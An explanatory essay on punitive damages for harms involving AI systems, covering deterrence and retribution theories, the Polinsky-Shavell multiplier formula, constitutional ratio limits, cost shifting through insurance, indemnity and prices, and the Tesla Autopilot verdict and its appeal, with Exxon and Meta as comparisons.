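# Punitive damages in AI harm cases when the defendant can pass on the cost

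## What punitive damages are for and how their cost can be moved

Punitive damages are money that a civil court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter the conduct. Early English and American courts called them "exemplary" damages. American juries award them in tort cases, which are civil suits over wrongs other than breach of contract. Companies that build AI systems have no general exemption. When a company loses such a case, someone else sometimes bears the cost, and lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how much the damages still punish the company when that happens.

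*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company that releases a powerful general-purpose model without carefully testing how criminals might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, somebody uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage to property. Suppose the victims sue the developer and prove losses of $10 million, and the jury adds $30 million in punitive damages after seeing a memo in which executives acknowledged the danger and chose to release the model anyway. The developer's insurer might pay the penalty, or a business customer might pay it because it signed a contract promising to cover the developer's legal liabilities. The developer might also pay the penalty itself and then raise its subscription prices. These are all forms of cost shifting, in which somebody other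 than the wrongdoer ends up paying. Whether the $30 million still does any good depends on what the jury meant it to achieve.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Compensatory damages pay for the harm a victim suffered. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that, in theory, they should leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and receiving the money, and never being injured. Under the negligence standard, as van der Merwe and colleagues describe it, a developer whose system causes physical harm or property damage may have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a populated area, a defendant has to pay even if it took every precaution.

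Punitive damages require much worse conduct than compensatory damages do. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This is stricter than the usual civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more likely true than not. Malice includes both intent to injure and "despicable conduct" by someone who willfully and consciously disregards the rights or safety of others. Fraud includes deliberately hiding a material fact to deprive a person of property or legal rights, or to injure them in some other way. Hardly any developer wants its model to hurt people, so an AI case would probably depend on whether the company consciously disregarded others' rights or safety, and the most important evidence would be what it knew before release.

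A California employer also does not owe punitive damages merely because an employee behaved despicably. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed the wrong, authorised or ratified it, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The developer of the worm-writing model could therefore owe punitive damages because of a memo from its chief executive, but not because a junior engineer quietly deleted a failed test result, unless somebody senior knew and approved.

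Other states word the threshold differently. Weil summarises current American law as requiring malice or recklessness, and notes that judges decide whether punitive damages are available and juries usually set the amount.

A legislature sets a civil penalty by statute, usually as an amount or a maximum for each violation, so a company can look up the maximum before it acts. The money goes to the state. By contrast, a jury sets punitive damages afterwards, although most states have enacted caps, multipliers or other limits, and the plaintiff normally keeps the money. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not cover punitive damages, because they go to a private party. The Court left open whether the ban would apply if the state took a share, as some states do. Utah's statute, as it stood in 2008, gave the plaintiff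 the first $50,000 of a punitive award and half of anything above that.

### Retribution and deterrence

In 2008 the Supreme Court described a consensus that punitive damages aim mainly at retribution and at deterring harmful conduct. The legal scholar Dan Markel quotes the passage in *How Should Punitive Damages Work?* (2009) and complains that courts seldom analyse either aim. Judges rarely ask jurors to separate the amount needed to punish a defendant from the amount needed for deterrence. This distinction matters more when the defendant can pass on the cost.

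Retribution requires that the wrongdoer, and not someone else, suffer a setback because of the wrong and in proportion to it. In *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962), a case about insurance, Judge John Minor Wisdom reasoned that the party responsible should ultimately bear the punitive damages. If the insurer pays the $30 million, the jury has condemned the developer, but the developer keeps its money. The insurance scholar Tom Baker thinks this overstates the problem. Baker argues that an insured award is still a public statement about the victim's worth, and that it still hurts the defendant because insurance becomes more expensive and harder to get and a business loses goodwill. Markel agrees, provided the defendant also pays part of the award out of its own money.

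Companies pose a harder problem for retribution, even when no insurer is involved. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued that an award against a corporation often does not increase the punishment of the employees who were to blame, and falls on shareholders and customers instead. They developed the point in a Supreme Court brief filed jointly with the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian research organisation, in a case where an Oregon jury had ordered the cigarette maker Philip Morris to pay $79.5 million in punitive damages to a smoker's widow. They argued that the company might be unable to identify the culpable employees, because people make decisions jointly and can hide their part in them. It might already have punished those employees as heavily as it could because of the compensatory damages alone. Or they might have retired or died,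 which was a real possibility at Philip Morris because the fraud had mainly happened decades earlier. Polinsky and Shavell suspected that people who were not truly culpable would bear virtually all of the $79.5 million.

Someone who believes a corporation itself can deserve punishment could reject this conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell rejected that belief because a corporation is an artificial entity. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a company is, and evidence about who paid can't settle it. California's managing-agent rule partly answers the objection by tying the penalty to wrongdoing by people near the top, although those people still don't pay it themselves.

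Deterrence depends less on who suffers. It only requires that carelessness cost the developer more than care would. In the brief's example, a company that can save $100 by leaving out a safety device will buy the device if leaving it out would cost $200 in damages, whether the company earns thousands of dollars a year or billions. The developer's incentive depends on the loss it expects at the time it decides how careful to be.

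When a developer raises its subscription fee to recover a punitive award, customers who did nothing wrong bear the expense, which is hard to defend as retribution. To an economist, however, the same price rise can be a sign that liability is working. Shavell explains in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) that when firms must pay for the harm they do to strangers, their prices tend to reflect the full social cost of production, and consumers buy accordingly. The firm also loses some sales when it raises its price, particularly if a more careful rival can charge less, so it would still have done better to take precautions that cost less than the liability.

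A customer's promise to pay whatever the developer owes can instead let the developer skip its safety tests and lose nothing. This happens when the customer must pay the same amount however the developer behaves and the developer gave up nothing for the promise. Deterrence survives cost shifting to the extent that the party that chose to be careless ends up bearing the cost. With insurance, that depends largely on how the insurer sets its premiums.

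### How large should the award be?

Compensation alone would deter wrongdoing if wrongdoers always paid for the harm they caused, but many do not. Judge Guido Calabresi listed the reasons in *Ciraolo v. City of New York* (2000): victims may not realise they have been wronged, may not be able to identify who did it, may find that a lawsuit costs more than it would bring in, or may be too poor and unfamiliar with the courts to sue. AI adds further difficulties. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

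Polinsky and Shavell concluded that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The amount follows from a short calculation. Let *H* be the harm, *p* the chance that a court holds the injurer liable, and *D* the total damages if it does. Before the event, the injurer expects to pay *p* × *D*. For that expected payment to equal the harm, *D* must be *H*/*p*. Compensation already accounts for *H*, so the punitive part is

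*H*/*p* − *H* = *H*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the worm case *H* is $10 million. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of being held liable, total damages should be $10 million ÷ 0.25, or $40 million, of which $30 million is punitive. If $6 million of testing would have prevented the harm, a developer that owed only compensation would skip the tests, because its expected damages without them would be $2.5 million (25% of $10 million). With the multiplier, its expected damages would be $10 million (25% of $40 million), so it would run the tests. If the tests cost $12 million, the developer would skip them either way, and on this theory it should, because they would cost more than the harm they prevent.

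| Chance of liability (*p*) | Total damages for $10 million of harm | Punitive part | Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | $20 million | $10 million | 1 |
| 1/3 | $30 million | $20 million | 2 |
| 1/4 | $40 million | $30 million | 3 |
| 1/10 | $100 million | $90 million | 9 |
| 1/20 | $200 million | $190 million | 19 |

Some judges have reasoned the same way. Rhee's *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* discusses *Mathias v. Accor*, where the court thought that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should be punished twice as heavily when caught.

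The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky for AI. One is that the injurer weighs money against money. In their brief with the Cato Institute, Polinsky and Shavell contrast this with a person who wants to destroy a neighbour's flower garden out of spite. It might take a threat of $5,000 to stop a rich person and only $500 to stop someone of modest means. A company out for profit gets no such pleasure from causing harm, so they think its wealth should not affect the award. That seems right for most companies most of the time. Another assumption is that the injurer's gains are legitimate. Diamond, an economist who has modelled punitive damages, separates reckless disregard, which can arise in a legitimate activity that puts others at risk, from malice, where society need not count the wrongdoer's gain as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell accept that malicious acts may call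 for punitive damages that remove the illicit gain, however likely the wrongdoer was to escape liability.

A court also needs a figure for *p*, and nobody has a good one for harms caused by AI. In the worm case, a jury that put the chance of liability at one in ten instead of one in four would triple the punitive award. Courts may also be more likely to punish serious misconduct than slight misconduct, so *p* may not be fixed. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) showed that, depending on the enforcement regime, the best penalty can be lower or higher than the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

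Finally, damages deter an injurer only to the extent that it can pay them. If the developer has only $15 million, a 25% chance of a $40 million judgment costs it at most $3.75 million in expectation, so it will not spend $6 million on tests. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay a judgment in full.

The main retributive objection is that the formula ignores blame. If executives release a model they know is dangerous, and everybody can see at once whose model did the damage, *p* is 1 and the punitive award is zero. If a developer makes an honest mistake that is very hard to trace, and *p* is one in ten, it owes punitive damages of nine times the compensation. To a retributivist this is backwards. The formula also lets a company, in effect, buy the right to injure people. Markel, who would let courts make separate awards for deterrence and retribution, thinks that damages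 set by the formula punish a defendant no more than a state's incorporation fee does.

Economists tend to accept the implication. Calandrillo (2010) argued that courts must impose punitive damages for deterrence when a defendant has escaped liability before, even if its behaviour was not egregious, and that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices. American law has not adopted this approach. In California, a plaintiff who proves only that a developer usually escapes liability for its mistakes gets no punitive damages.

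### The constitutional limits

The Supreme Court has also limited how much a jury can award. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who was not told that BMW had repainted his new car. The jury had valued his loss at $4,000. The Court held that a grossly excessive award violates the Due Process Clause, and it gave courts three guideposts for judging excess: how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, which matters most; how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff; and how it compares with the civil penalties authorised or imposed in similar cases.

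The Court made the comparison with harm much more definite in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), when it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The majority wrote that, in practice, "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio between punitive and compensatory ..." to a significant degree will satisfy due process. Federal maritime cases have a tighter limit of one to one, from *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008).

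Under the Polinsky and Shavell formula, punitive damages of nine times compensation, the highest whole multiple within the single-digit line, correspond to a one-in-ten chance of liability. The $30 million award in the worm case is three times compensation, well below that line. If the developer had only a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the formula would call for nineteen times compensation, and the award would probably not survive constitutional review. The Constitution therefore limits deterrence most when wrongdoers are hardest to catch.

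The line is a presumption, not a cap. In the Philip Morris case, the jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, nearly a hundred times as much. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court sent the case back to Oregon, but on a different ground. It held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the suit, because the defendant has no chance to defend itself against their claims. Oregon's highest court upheld the award again. In 2009 the Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal without deciding whether the amount was excessive, and the award stood.

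The rule about nonparties is a bigger obstacle to the formula than the ratio is. One of the economists' main reasons for multiplying damages is that most victims never sue, so one plaintiff's award has to cover the harm to all of them. Markel reads *Williams* as forbidding this and allowing a multiplier only for the chance that this plaintiff would have gone uncompensated. If the plaintiff had a one-in-three chance of discovering who caused the harm, the jury could add punitive damages of twice the compensation. Thomas Colby, another legal scholar, thinks a state could still make a defendant pay for all the harm it did if the state treated the money as regulation and not as punishment. Markel doubts that the justices would have written an opinion so easy to get around. The difference could be large in AI cases. On either view, a victim of the worm who might easily have failed to trace it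 to the developer's model can ask for a multiplier. On Markel's view, the thousands who lost a few hundred dollars each and never sued would count only if somebody brought them into the case, such as through a class action.

### The routes by which the cost moves

Insurance moves the cost of an award to an insurer, in return for a premium that the developer pays in advance. Contractual indemnity, one party's promise to cover another's losses or legal liability, moves it to a customer, a supplier or another business partner. Higher prices spread it among the people who buy the product. A tax deduction passes part of it to the public, and Markel notes that companies deduct settlement payments as a cost of doing business, even when part of the money settles a claim for punitive damages. Bankruptcy leaves much of the cost with the victims and the developer's other creditors, who may collect only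 a fraction of what the developer owes them. Public indemnity, a government's promise to cover some of an industry's liability, puts the cost on taxpayers.

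## Tesla's $200 million award and the search for a predictable amount

Developers, insurers and customers can plan for a punitive award only if they have some idea of how large it might be. Legislatures and courts have tried to make the amount easier to predict, mostly by limiting it to a multiple of the compensatory damages. In a Florida lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, such a limit would either reduce the $200 million award by $72 million or leave it unchanged, depending on which compensatory figure the judges multiply.

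### The crash and the trial

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

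Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and also sued Tesla in federal court. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Key Largo case was harder to defend because the victims were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on Autopilot.

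The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as software to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief says that none of these was standard in 2019, and that the extra braking might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

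Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages, so a defect alone is not enough. Its supreme court has said that a carmaker's recklessness must be equivalent to manslaughter. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the punitive claim against Tesla go to trial because there was enough evidence that the company knew about Autopilot's dangers (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*).

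Most of that evidence concerned what Tesla knew and what it had failed to study. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) summarises the plaintiffs' case in order to rebut it. The plaintiffs used a company representative's testimony to argue that Tesla had not studied whether drivers followed the system's rules, how quickly people could react to avoid an accident, or how Autopilot performed on poor roads. They also cited earlier Autopilot crashes and 2016 statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to show that the company knew some drivers ignored its warnings. The defence law firm WSHB adds that the punitive claim was also based on marketing that suggested Autopilot could do more than it safely could.

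Tesla replied that it had studied driver attention, met every industry standard, and in 2016 introduced a "three strikes" rule that switched Autopilot off when drivers ignored warnings. It argued that the plaintiffs had shown only that experts disagreed about whether it had done enough. This is a serious argument under a manslaughter standard, but a company that knows people are misusing a product and keeps advertising it in a way that may encourage the misuse has more to explain than one whose engineers misjudged a risk.

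The jury also heard about missing crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs the data did not exist, and they had it only because a forensic expert recovered it. In a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla attached to its motion, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said the car had detected the end of the road several seconds ahead, as well as the parked vehicle, but neither warned McGee nor braked. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

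Cummings believed the jury had awarded punitive damages because of this cover-up. If so, that was a problem for the award, because according to Tesla, the judge had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell would have considered the handling of the data relevant, because a company that withholds evidence is more likely to escape liability.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at $70 million for Angulo's injuries and $59 million for Benavides's death, a total of $129 million. The plaintiffs had asked for $109 million. Tesla's share came to $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The jurors did not have to explain that figure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm that supports Tesla, points out that they made no specific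 findings about the company's moral culpability.

The jurors may have considered Tesla's wealth. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers told them that the company was worth roughly $77 billion, or $33.7 million for each day since the crash, and that $236 million would be a rounding error. The $200 million award equals about six days at that rate and about a quarter of one percent of Tesla's net worth, so on this measure the lawyers had reason to call such an amount small. But a company can't easily predict an award that depends on how lawyers on both sides describe its balance sheet.

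The plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million before trial, according to a later court filing reported by Fortune (2025). Tesla refused, and the judgment was four times that amount.

### Three times what?

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times each claimant's compensatory damages. The limit is higher for companies that are motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain and whose managers know the conduct is unreasonably dangerous. There is no limit for defendants who specifically intend to cause harm. Tesla says the plaintiffs gave up any attempt to prove that a higher cap applied.

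Michigan Public (2025) reported Tesla's claim that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla itself owed, which would reduce the whole judgment to $172 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was based on all of the compensatory damages. In its motion, however, Tesla bases its argument for the cap on the statute and the plaintiffs' waiver, not a separate contract, so the "agreement" may have been little more than that waiver.

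The two sides disagree about whether to measure the punitive award against Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full $129 million. The $200 million award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only 1.6 times the full sum. A cap of three times compensation would be $127.7 million based on Tesla's share and $387 million based on the full sum, so on the plaintiffs' reading the cap wouldn't reduce the award.

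| Possible result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of three times the full $129 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| One times Tesla's share, after the cut in compensation that Tesla wants | $23 million | $46 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

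Even if the punitive damages only equaled its share of the compensatory damages, Tesla would pay more than the $60 million settlement it turned down. To pay less, it would have to get the compensatory damages cut as well, or defeat the punitive claim altogether.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Judge Bloom used the full $129 million as her base for judging whether the award was proportionate. Tesla's supporters cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023) in response. The jury in that case awarded $300,000 in compensation, found the tobacco company half responsible, and added $16 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court compared the $16 million with the company's $150,000 share and found it excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation says this effectively settles which base to use, but Tesla conceded that the court had not expressly interpreted the cap. The choice of base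 made little practical difference in *Coates* because the punitive award was 107 times the company's share and 53 times the full compensation, both far above a ratio of three.

The statute's wording somewhat favours Tesla, because it refers to damages "awarded" and the judgment awarded the plaintiffs only $42.57 million from Tesla. Tesla also gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for $300,000 of harm. That defendant's share would be $3,000, but a cap based on the full harm would allow $900,000 in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

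Limiting punitive damages to a multiple of the defendant's share of the harm has an awkward result too. If a product's main fault is that it tempts people to be careless, there will usually be a careless person to share the blame, and the cap shrinks as that person's share grows. Suppose a business uses an AI system carelessly and causes $10 million of harm, and a jury finds the developer 20% responsible because it knew about such misuse and did nothing. A cap of three times the full harm would allow $30 million in punitive damages, while a cap of three times the developer's share would allow $6 million. Developers of general-purpose systems will often be able to point to someone who misused the system, so the choice between these two caps may matter more to them than whether the multiple is three or four.

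### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. According to Insurance Journal, she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and thought Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to "three times the net compensatory damages", where "net" means Tesla's share. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Electrek noted that about three weeks earlier, the fundraising committee of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. That firm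 has many clients, and nobody has shown that the donation was connected to Tesla.

Tesla's strongest precedent also involves an Autopilot crash in Florida, which killed Jeremy Banner in 2019. A trial judge allowed his estate to seek punitive damages, but a state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025, holding that the estate had not shown the necessary level of negligence (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025). Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it was decided before any trial and concerned whether the estate could add the claim. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the estate had already finished gathering evidence by then. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with the Foundation, the punitive award could fall to zero, and the argument about the cap would no longer matter to Tesla.

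The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the latest update in its case summary is its own July 9 brief.

It is hard to tell whether the award has made Tesla more careful. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* reports that the company settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict, so the award evidently changed how it handled litigation. Tesla also stopped selling Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, but it dropped the Autopilot name to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales in California, after a judge there found the marketing misleading. The threat to sales may have mattered more than the $200 million, most or all of which Tesla still hopes not to pay.

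### Why the Supreme Court chose one to one

In its post-trial motion, Tesla also asked the court to limit punitive damages to the company's share of compensatory damages, which is less than Florida's cap allows. The Washington Legal Foundation supports this one-to-one limit by citing *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the case in which the Supreme Court considered predictability most closely.

In March 1989 the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had been drinking, and there was evidence that Exxon knew he had relapsed into alcoholism and left him in command. In 1994 a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon to fishermen, landowners and others who depended on the coast. After years of appeals the Ninth Circuit cut the award to $2.5 billion. That was 4.9 times the trial court's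 estimate of the relevant compensatory damages, close to the ratio of 4.7 to 1 in Tesla's case. The Supreme Court then cut the award to $507.5 million, equal to the estimated compensatory damages.

Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, objected to "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards", though he did not think juries generally awarded too much. He thought that even Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for morality and wants to know only what the courts will do to him, should be able to get some idea of the stakes before choosing what to do. He also thought that similar wrongdoers should receive similar punishments, as they more or less do under criminal sentencing guidelines.

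The Court considered three ways to make punitive awards more predictable. It could give juries better instructions, but the justices doubted that any wording would produce consistent amounts. It could set a dollar cap, but injuries differ too much for one figure to suit all, and judges have no good way to update it for inflation. That left a ratio to compensatory damages, which already reflect the size of the injury.

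The Court chose the ratio by looking at what juries and judges had awarded. Several studies put the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages below one to one. Souter reasoned that cases at or below the median probably represented ordinary punishable conduct. Exxon had been reckless, but it had not meant to cause a spill or acted mainly for profit. Its victims had suffered large losses and a huge oil spill was unlikely to go unnoticed, so extra damages weren't needed to encourage lawsuits or make up for wrongdoers who escape. The Court set one to one, slightly above the median, as the upper limit for cases of this kind.

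The Court rejected a three-to-one ratio, the most common in state caps, because states apply it to many kinds of misconduct, including deliberate wrongdoing. It also gave little weight to statutes that triple a plaintiff's damages, partly because Congress often uses them to encourage private lawsuits.

The median supports the limit less than it appears to, because the studies did not sort awards by how badly each defendant had behaved. The justices had to assume that merely reckless defendants clustered in the lower half. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted the need for some limit but would have kept the $2.5 billion award, because he thought Exxon's conduct was bad enough to justify an exception.

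*Exxon* binds only maritime cases because federal courts develop maritime law themselves when Congress has not acted, much as state courts develop the law of car accidents. The justices could therefore choose a rule they thought sensible. In a Florida car case, federal judges have to follow Florida's rule unless the result violates the Constitution, which sets only an outer limit.

Tesla argues that the outer limit in its case is also one to one. It relies on a sentence in *State Farm v. Campbell* saying that this ratio might be the most due process permits when compensation is substantial. Tesla also cites a Seventh Circuit decision that cut an award from $280 million to $140 million. The judges observed that no court had upheld punitive damages of more than $200 million at a ratio of two to one or higher. The Washington Legal Foundation lists several other federal appeals decisions that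 applied a one-to-one ratio outside maritime law.

These decisions make a large reduction quite plausible but not automatic. *Campbell* qualifies its suggested ratio with "perhaps", and courts also consider how badly the defendant behaved. The Eleventh Circuit could think Tesla's conduct worse than Exxon's if it accepts that the company encouraged misuse to sell cars. That may be harder to argue because the plaintiffs chose not to pursue Florida's exception for financial gain.

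### How unpredictable are punitive awards?

A punitive award of $200 million to two sets of plaintiffs is very unusual. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in 2005 only about 5% of plaintiffs who won a state civil trial received punitive damages, and that the median award was $64,000.

In *Exxon* the Court relied most heavily on *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (2006), a study of trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001 by the legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues. In jury trials the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62, but the mean was 2.9 and the standard deviation was 13.8. Most awards were modest, but a few were many times the harm. In trials decided by judges, the median was similar, at 0.66, but the mean was 1.6 and the standard deviation was 4.5.

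Eisenberg did not think the system was out of control. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells later argued, in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010), that the Court had made too much of the spread, because very high ratios occur mainly when compensation is small. A plaintiff who lost $1,000 and receives $50,000 in punitive damages has a ratio of 50 to 1, which raises the average ratio even though the award is too small to threaten a large company.

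The economists Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi reached a more worrying conclusion in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (2004). They collected 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Juries had made 95% of them, and the size of these awards had no significant correlation with the compensatory damages. In ordinary state trials from 1996, juries were also more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and they awarded larger amounts.

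Eisenberg and Martin Wells reanalysed the data on the largest awards and found a strong relationship between punitive and compensatory damages after all. Much of the dispute is about method. If researchers use raw dollars, a few multi-billion-dollar verdicts can dominate the results. Eisenberg and Wells used logarithms, which compare awards by proportion, so that going from $100 million to $200 million counts as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. That seems better for figures spread over such a wide range. Leaving out every award below $100 million also makes any relationship with compensation harder to see.

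Still, a strong relationship on a logarithmic scale can leave a lot of uncertainty in dollars. Being able to predict an award only to within a factor of five would still be useful for understanding juries, but an insurer deciding whether to cover a developer for $40 million or $200 million would want a more precise estimate.

Experiments suggest that some of the uncertainty comes from asking jurors to choose a dollar amount. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave descriptions of injuries to 899 people eligible for jury service. People largely agreed when they rated on a numbered scale how outrageous the conduct was and how severely the company should be punished, but they disagreed much more when they had to choose an amount in dollars. A later study by the same researchers used more than 500 mock juries and found that deliberation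 tended to make dollar awards higher and less predictable. Exxon had helped to fund some of this research, and the Supreme Court declined to rely on it. The results still fit the Tesla trial rather well, since the jury had to turn its opinion of the company into dollars and the plaintiffs' lawyers gave it some very large numbers to start from.

### Can a company just pay?

A company that knows its maximum penalty can compare it with the cost of being careful, and may decide to pay the penalty. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, after evidence that Ford had known about cheap ways to make the tank safer. The judges worried that manufacturers might treat compensatory damages as "a part of the cost of doing business". Companies could treat punitive damages the same way if they were a fixed multiple of compensation.

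*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a well-known experiment on the same theme at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of the centres introduced a fine of about $3 for parents who collected their children late, and late arrivals roughly doubled. Parents apparently stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A much larger fine would presumably have got them there on time, and corporations may respond differently from parents.

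An economist would answer that paying and carrying on is acceptable if the penalty, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, covers the harm. A cap on punitive damages can keep the penalty below that level. In the worm example, a cap of one times compensation would limit the developer's total liability to $20 million. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected cost would be at most $5 million, so it would skip the $6 million of tests. A cap of three times compensation would be just as predictable and would still allow the $40 million total that made testing worthwhile.

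Uncertainty doesn't fix a penalty that is too low on average. A company that cares only about expected cost will treat a certain $20 million penalty the same as a 50% chance of a $40 million one. A cap cuts the largest awards without raising the small ones, which lowers the average. To make awards more consistent without weakening deterrence, lawmakers would have to raise the low awards as well as cut the high ones.

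For some conduct, society doesn't want a company to weigh the costs at all. The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay for doing something permitted, from sanctions, which they pay for doing something forbidden. A sanction can be fully predictable and still deter if it exceeds anything the wrongdoer could gain. A one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages does not guarantee that, because it is based on the victim's loss, not the company's profit.

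On Tesla's side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers, including a trade association for insurers, argue that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if juries can impose large, unpredictable punitive damages. The concern is reasonable, because a cautious firm may drop a useful product to avoid a small chance of ruin. But the evidence Tesla's supporters offer is thin. The Washington Legal Foundation relies on a 1989 article and a 2012 paper, neither of which concerned driver assistance.

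### Counting violations: New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta

A civil penalty ought to be easier to predict than punitive damages, because the legislature writes the maximum into the statute. The federal motor vehicle safety law allows a penalty of up to $21,000 for each violation in each vehicle, and Tesla calculates that the jury's $200 million award was more than 9,500 times as large. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that the same law allows up to $105 million for a related series of violations. The award is less than twice that amount. Tesla uses the smaller figure because only one car was involved in the crash, but the plaintiffs complained about a design that Tesla had put in many cars.

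New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook, shows how large penalties can become without an overall maximum. The state sued over the scandal involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe decided that Facebook had misled people in the state about their privacy and harmful content. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found 43,899,720 wilful violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $5,000, so the total could reach about $219.5 billion.

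Judge Francis Mathew wrote that the conduct supported the full $5,000 for each violation, citing the involvement of senior leaders, its duration and "the size of New Mexico audiences reached" (Vanian, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty*). But on October 21 he reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $569 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion (*New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion*, 2026).

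The jury found roughly 20 violations for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million or so residents. The total of 44 million reflects the size of Meta's audience, not the number of times Meta decided to mislead people. A lawyer who knew the $5,000 maximum per violation could not have predicted the total penalty without also predicting how a court would count violations. Although the statute capped the amount per violation, Meta was less able than Tesla to foresee the total. The statutory maximum was about 65 times the sum Meta proposed, while the jury's award against Tesla was less than five times the one-to-one figure that Tesla proposed as a fallback.

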